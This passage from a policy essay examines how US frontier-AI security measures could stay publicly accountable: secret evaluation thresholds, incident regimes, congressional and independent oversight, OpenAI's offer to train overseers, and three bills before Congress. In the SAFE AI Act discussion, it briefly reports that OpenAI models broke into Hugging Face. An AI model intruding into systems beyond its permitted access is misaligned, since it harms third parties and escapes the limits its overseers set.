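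Officials must end a security measure once the threat is gone, and should ideally announce that they have. Guarding a set of weights has a fairly natural limit, because the weights are no longer worth extraordinary protection once anyone can download an equally capable model. By the British institute's figures, that may take less than a year for cyber skills. Officials have given no date or condition for publishing the framework. Floyd says a measure that was never justified should end immediately.

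The same warning about cyberattacks can justify guarding model weights but not hiding the procedure. A defender of the government might reply that keeping seven pages private is too minor to count as securitisation. That may be right, but then officials should justify it by the ordinary standards for withholding a document, without appealing to national survival.

Floyd's standard is demanding, and she accepts that possibly no real securitisation has ever met it. Meeting it makes a measure permissible but not compulsory. In a later chapter, *When is securitization morally required*, she argues that securitisation becomes a duty only as a last resort, after less harmful methods have failed. A government would be closer to having this duty if it had tried and failed to get companies to secure their model weights voluntarily.

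Just war theory normally asks whether a legitimate authority made the decision, but Floyd's criteria leave this out because bodies other than states can securitise too. Ian Loader, a criminologist who replied in Floyd's symposium, was surprised that she doesn't require an audience to accept the measure as legitimate. A secret programme could therefore meet every criterion without anyone outside it being consulted. Loader also points out that officials often deny they are securitising anything. They would probably deny it about a review that the president's order calls voluntary. The criteria are useful for judging a measure, but someone other than the officials responsible for it has to apply them.

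### One mistake under three institutions

Suppose a test wrongly finds that a new model cannot break into the controls of water treatment plants. The developer releases it, and criminals use it to cut off a town's water for a week.

If the company ran the test, the town can sue, and a court can order the company to hand over its internal messages. Customers may leave and the board may dismiss the chief executive. But the town first has to discover that the criminals used this model, and the company may be the only one that knows. The company might also settle on condition that the details stay private. If the criminals had tried and failed, probably nobody outside the company would have heard about it.

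A civilian regulator could require AI companies to report security problems. Ortega (2025) proposes in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that before releasing a frontier model, a developer should write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if no one got hurt. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then examine the model, find the cause and make all relevant developers fix it.

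Ortega copies most of this from the American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. A 1975 government study estimated that the worst nuclear plant accident could immediately kill up to about 3,000 people, yet a civilian commission regulates the plants. This suggests that a civilian body can oversee a danger to national security. The proposal alone would not make anything public, because the reports go to the agency. The town would learn most if the agency published its findings, as American air crash investigators do.

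If the NSA had run the test, it might have known from its spying that somebody was planning to attack water plants, which neither the company nor the regulator could have found out. That knowledge could have prevented the episode. If the episode had happened anyway, secrecy would have made it hard for the town to win in court. Members of the intelligence committees could have questioned the director but could not have told the town what they heard.

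| | Company | Civilian regulator | Security agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Publishes what it chooses and what the law demands | Normally publishes rules and reasons; has to answer records requests, with exceptions | Briefs the president and some legislators; publishes little |
| Questioning | Directors and investors ask; courts and legislators can if they know of a problem | Anyone can comment on a proposed rule; legislators and courts can examine it openly | Cleared legislators and inspectors ask in private; judges usually defer |
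| Consequences | Customers leave, victims sue, or the board dismisses managers | Courts strike down rules; Congress or the president can step in | Congress or the president can step in, but voters seldom know enough to press them |

A security agency has one clear advantage over a company, because some elected officials have a right to question it even when nothing has gone visibly wrong. For the town, though, the company may be easier to hold to account, because a court can force it to produce its records. The civilian regulator does best on all three parts if it is independent and has enough staff, though the Atomic Energy Commission was civilian and did badly. A regulator would also need intelligence agencies to tell it about spies and planned attacks, so the practical choice is often which body makes the final decision and which advises.

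### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts: whether companies can keep foreign spies out with moderate government help, whether a merged American project would make China speed up, whether AI will soon be able to replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal can stop a coup, and whether a particular document would help an attacker. Better evidence could narrow all of these disagreements. But intelligence agencies hold the best evidence on theft and foreign projects, and they would gain power if the answers favoured security control, so outsiders have reason to want somebody independent to check it.

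Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Forethought asks whether one should prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. Two people could agree on both probabilities and still answer differently. They could also disagree about whether a government should put its own citizens' safety ahead of everyone else's, or whether the public has a right to make a decision that experts would make better.

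When the subject is technical, it is easy to confuse questions of fact with judgements about acceptable risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that before the first atomic test, some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. The scientists then used physics to calculate that the real risk was lower, and the test went ahead. But Compton's limit was a judgement on behalf of everyone on Earth, almost none of whom knew the project existed.

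## Can AI be governed as a security matter and still answer to the public?

The American government's handling of software flaws is a modest counterexample to Wæver's view that reformers could not return an issue to ordinary politics while still treating it as a matter of security. When the NSA finds an unknown flaw in a popular web browser, officials can tell the manufacturer, who will repair it, or keep quiet so that American spies can use it. The procedure for choosing was secret for years. The EFF sued for it in 2014 and obtained a redacted copy, and in November 2017 the White House published a charter that names the agencies involved and lists what they must weigh. Congress later required a yearly public count, which shows that officials disclosed 39 flaws in 2023.

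The agencies did not publish how many flaws they kept secret, and the charter lets them leave some out of the process, so outsiders can't tell whether the 39 they disclosed is a lot. But people can read the charter and debate the procedure, even though the NSA runs the secretariat and the flaws are still a security matter. The subject is at least as sensitive as a test of AI models.

### Publishing the procedure and keeping the test secret

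Officials could treat frontier models the same way. A public document would set out the procedure, including how officials choose trusted partners and how a developer can object. The tasks and scoring would go in a classified annex. Once a year, officials would publish how many models they reviewed, how many passed the threshold and how long developers waited.

The small company in the earlier example, whose hospital security tool scored 33 on a secret test with a threshold of 30, would still not know which tasks its tool completed. But it would know whom to write to and what officials had to consider. Voters might learn from the summary that officials had reviewed twelve models and delayed three. Because they could not tell whether those three were dangerous, the summary would let them ask questions but give them no way to impose consequences.

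The summary could also be accurate but useless. Deeks wants "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use AI, including how it tests its data and trains staff not to trust a system too readily. Patel warns that such explanations could be boilerplate, and she is not optimistic, given the agencies' habits. A law that lists the numbers officials must publish would leave them less room for boilerplate than a general duty to be open.

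Patel thinks agencies can publish more than people commonly assume. She cites the surveillance court's declassified opinions, which have shown the public how some programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules, even with passages blacked out. Agencies also make public statements when they need other people to act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that in early December the NSA urged "immediate" upgrades to cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

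Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked in September for formal discussions between the National Security Council, AI developers and cyber experts (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Such contact between officials and companies could help officials understand the threats, but the public would learn about the discussions only if someone published an account.

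### Putting dates on secrets and powers

Under Obama's classification order, an AI threshold could stay secret for ten years or more. A much shorter limit would fit the technology better, because open models catch up with closed ones in cyber skills within months, and after that keeping the threshold secret protects little. Congress could require officials to publish each threshold a year after they replace it, unless somebody outside the agency agrees to an extension. A few details would need to stay secret longer, such as an unrepaired vulnerability in a water system.

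Congress can also put an expiry date on the power itself. Officials must then ask Congress to renew it, which is one of the few ways to hold them accountable without waiting for a scandal. Section 215 of the Patriot Act had an expiry date, but this did nothing to stop the telephone programme while the programme was secret. The section lapsed in June 2015, two years after Snowden's leaks, and Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the next day. An expiry date therefore helps only if legislators and voters know what Congress is renewing, so the public summary should come out some months before the vote.

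The NSA director's authority over covered frontier models has no expiry date. It comes from an executive order, which stays in force until a president changes it. Developers might dislike a law that expires every three years, because they could not plan around it, and the power could lapse at a bad moment. Congress has usually dealt with expiring powers by passing short extensions.

### Outsiders with security clearances

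The USA Freedom Act requires the surveillance court to keep a list of at least five outside lawyers eligible for security clearances, and to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge explains why an appointment is not appropriate. In 2018 some of these lawyers argued that the FBI was breaking a new law by not keeping separate records of its searches for information about Americans. The court agreed, the government lost most of its appeal in 2019, and the FBI changed its procedures. The dispute became public that October.

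This restored questioning and a real consequence to a forum that had heard only one side for decades. But the lawyers still depend on a judge to appoint them, and they have no client to tell them what is missing from the file.

That second weakness is serious for AI. A cleared advocate for the small company could read the test and its score, but might not spot the eight routine checks that the company would recognise at once. The advocate could interview the company's engineers before opening the file, as security-cleared advocates in British courts do with the people they represent, and could bring a cleared engineer along. Patel suggests that the surveillance court could also examine the role of AI in its existing reviews of the ground rules for surveillance of foreigners abroad, which targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024.

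Legislators need technical help too. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when it stopped funding the office. Patel asks whether members would need case studies or simulations to understand how a military system behaves. A few engineers with security clearances and no product to sell would help members understand. They could run the test themselves on a model with known weaknesses and tell the committee whether the test found those weaknesses.

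Senator Wyden knew the answer but could not say it, a problem that better staff would not solve. House and Senate rules allow each chamber's intelligence committee to vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full chamber can decide. The House committee used its rule in 2018 to release a memo about FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Democrats called the memo misleading, and the episode shows the danger of leaving disclosure to whichever party has the majority. Still, a committee could use this procedure to publish a short account of how the AI threshold works.

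### Deeks's remedies

Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework law for the government's own high-risk AI. The law would restrict what agencies may do, require them to report some uses to Congress as they report covert action and risky cyber operations, and ban AI from nuclear command and control. Congress would also receive notice of certain decisions, modeled on the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires a president to report within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities. A new Joint Committee on AI would receive much of this information.

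The War Powers Resolution is a discouraging model. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that months of air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities" and so did not trigger the resolution's sixty-day limit. Officials could make the same kind of argument about a duty to report "high-risk" uses of AI, and it would be harder to settle for the systems Patel describes, which run all day. A flat ban, like the one on nuclear command, is easier to apply because officials have less to define.

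The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a better precedent, though its members came to champion the nuclear industry. A committee on AI could partly avoid this by limiting how long members serve and publishing an annual report from the start.

Patel finds a similar conflict inside the agencies. Their chief AI officers have to promote AI while also ensuring that it is safe and respects people's rights, much as the old Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Patel worries that splitting the job might leave the safety half ignored. She would rather have Congress set minimum staffing for oversight offices and let them report directly to the committees.

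The closest thing to Deeks's framework law so far is a bill that Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced in June. According to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*, it would establish guardrails and oversight for autonomous weapons and AI surveillance systems.

### Overseers whom a president can dismiss

Deeks also suggests an expert oversight board, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which investigated the telephone programme. Patel calls this kind of body critical because it sits inside the executive branch and has access to secrets but works independently. She adds that the existing board would need a much wider mission and more money to cover AI. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) also argues for independent oversight, now that governments see advanced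 AI as a strategic national asset.

Such a body is hard to keep independent. On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including those at the Defense, State and Energy departments. The law required him to give Congress thirty days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, reasoning that Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again.

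A few days after removing the inspectors general, he removed the three members of the privacy board whom Democrats had chosen. That left one member, too few for the board to open a new investigation. Two of the three sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the removals were illegal because Congress had meant the board to be independent. An appeals court suspended Walton's order in July, so the two stayed out of office while the case continued.

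A new AI board with the same protections could lose its members just as quickly. The defence secretary can also stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, as long as Congress hears about it. Even so, a president who removes a watchdog has to do it publicly and can face political consequences, whereas nobody would have noticed a gap in oversight if the inspectors had never existed.

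Some forms of oversight depend less on who holds office. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, has technical specialists and staff with clearances, and the president cannot dismiss its head. Intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits, so a law on frontier models would have to give it access explicitly. A duty to publish can also be enforced after officials are dismissed, because anyone can sue under FOIA. Such lawsuits are slow, as Protect Democracy has found in trying to get the unpublished framework.

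Congress could go further and make the NSA director's authority to set a secret threshold lapse six months after the board loses its quorum. A president who wanted the power would then have a reason to keep enough members on the board. The risk is that senators who dislike the power could end it by refusing to confirm board members, and the privacy board has been empty for years before. Letting the Government Accountability Office step in during a vacancy would reduce that risk.

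Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas. That restores a good deal of congressional questioning without a new law. Congress will probably press hardest on matters that embarrass the president, which is useful but leaves much else unexamined.

### A supplier offers to train the overseers

In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), OpenAI promises democratic oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. OpenAI also plans to test tools that let reviewers examine the records behind a decision, such as what an official asked an AI system, what it answered and which other programs it used. The oversight bodies would keep control of their evidence and findings.

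OpenAI's reasoning is hard to fault, because a small team that reads files by hand cannot keep up with a system that makes thousands of recommendations a day. A log of those recommendations would also help the lawyer in Deeks's example, who sees only a confidence score of 0.91. The lawyer could find out which photographs the system had received, though probably not why it reached its conclusion.

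But OpenAI sells AI to the agencies these bodies oversee. Inspectors who are taught about AI by a supplier may learn to ask the questions it already knows how to answer. The credits also make the overseers customers, and OpenAI promises tools that work with other companies' models only "where feasible". In November it hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as an adviser on modernising national security. OpenAI says his work will include explaining the needs of national security institutions to its own teams. None of this shows bad faith, but the company gains if the agencies buy more AI and the overseers are comfortable with it.

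OpenAI has rules for a similar conflict in its programme for four outside groups that examine its models on site. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, includes conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and terms for publication. The August announcement has no such rules for the people who will train overseers. The on-site programme has critics too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot looks much more restrictive.

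The August plan gives the public little direct information, because its findings stay with authorised officials. In July, OpenAI published principles under which it would refuse some uses, including mass domestic surveillance, and compared its future decisions under them to case law. It intends to share those precedents within the company, so the citizens they affect would not be able to read them.

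The same principles contain a more useful commitment. OpenAI writes that powerful systems should not be deployed where nobody suitable can oversee them, and it suggests audit logs for risky uses. If OpenAI made complete logs a condition of its contracts, overseers could use them whether or not they took its training. Congress could pay for the training, and several suppliers and a few university critics could teach it. The $5 million is half of CAISI's yearly appropriation, so money need not be the obstacle.

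### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
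| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model must meet | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |

All three would leave the main decisions with a civilian department. Transformer reports that some legislators have instead discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State department, partly because Commerce exists to promote growth, which can conflict with safety. Energy also has security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Commerce does have a conflict of interest, but so does a defence department that buys AI, and the defence department publishes less. A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would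 make it harder for a White House to abolish the unit, though the bill would not require companies to follow its advice.

MONITOR would in effect turn the government's present informal approach into a licensing system. Developers could normally challenge the refusal of a licence in court, which they cannot do with an informal request like the one about GPT-5.6. Congress could still remove that right, as it did for most export controls. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" under the SAFE AI Act but does not explain who could appeal or to whom. In any of the bills, a clause on judicial review could matter more than detailed provisions on testing.

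SAFE would give the government the closest view of the models, because its evaluators would test them before companies use them, even internally. Such testing might have caught the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so Hugging Face could sue and a court could order OpenAI to produce its records. But the government would get the evaluators' findings first, and without a duty to publish them, the public could remain as uninformed as it is today.

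Independent auditors might be freer to speak, if they exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the audits and comparable transparency reports in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law depend on methods nobody has developed yet. FRONTIER and MONITOR also rely on outside auditors. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues. Auditors hired that quickly, by the companies they will judge, may not find much. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits and for standards set by the government. One of those groups was Common Cause, which had attacked the atomic energy committee fifty years earlier.

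The July version of FRONTIER, which Trahan has since revised, has the clearest rules about what companies would have to publish and who would be exempt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, describes the tiers. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The small company with the hospital tool would almost certainly be exempt, whereas a threshold based on cyber skills could cover it. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, defends this as a way to let smaller firms build things instead of dealing with red tape.

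The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defined a catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage thresholds that Ackerman objected to. A week without water in one town might not meet either threshold.

For that town, incident reports matter most, and states were the first to require them. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary with the names removed, so residents could learn how many serious incidents took place but not which companies to avoid. Ziosi and colleagues think California's choices in carrying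 out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). A federal law could improve on California's by publishing each report, including the company's name but not the method of attack, once the developer has fixed the fault.

All three federal bills target developers, so they would do little about AI inside secret programmes. An agency could buy a model that had passed every test and use it to choose whom to watch, and the problem Deeks describes would be as bad as before.

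SAFE's timetable is also awkward, because the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model, while most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, officials would have the strongest power in the bill without the published standards that are supposed to guide it. Congress could easily fix this with two requirements that the June letter to Anthropic would not have met: officials would have to publish a written explanation within, say, three days of any emergency order, and the order would expire after a month unless a court agreed to extend it.

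Trahan argues that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver the rules voters want. But all unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to start again in the next one. Any bill that passes then will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
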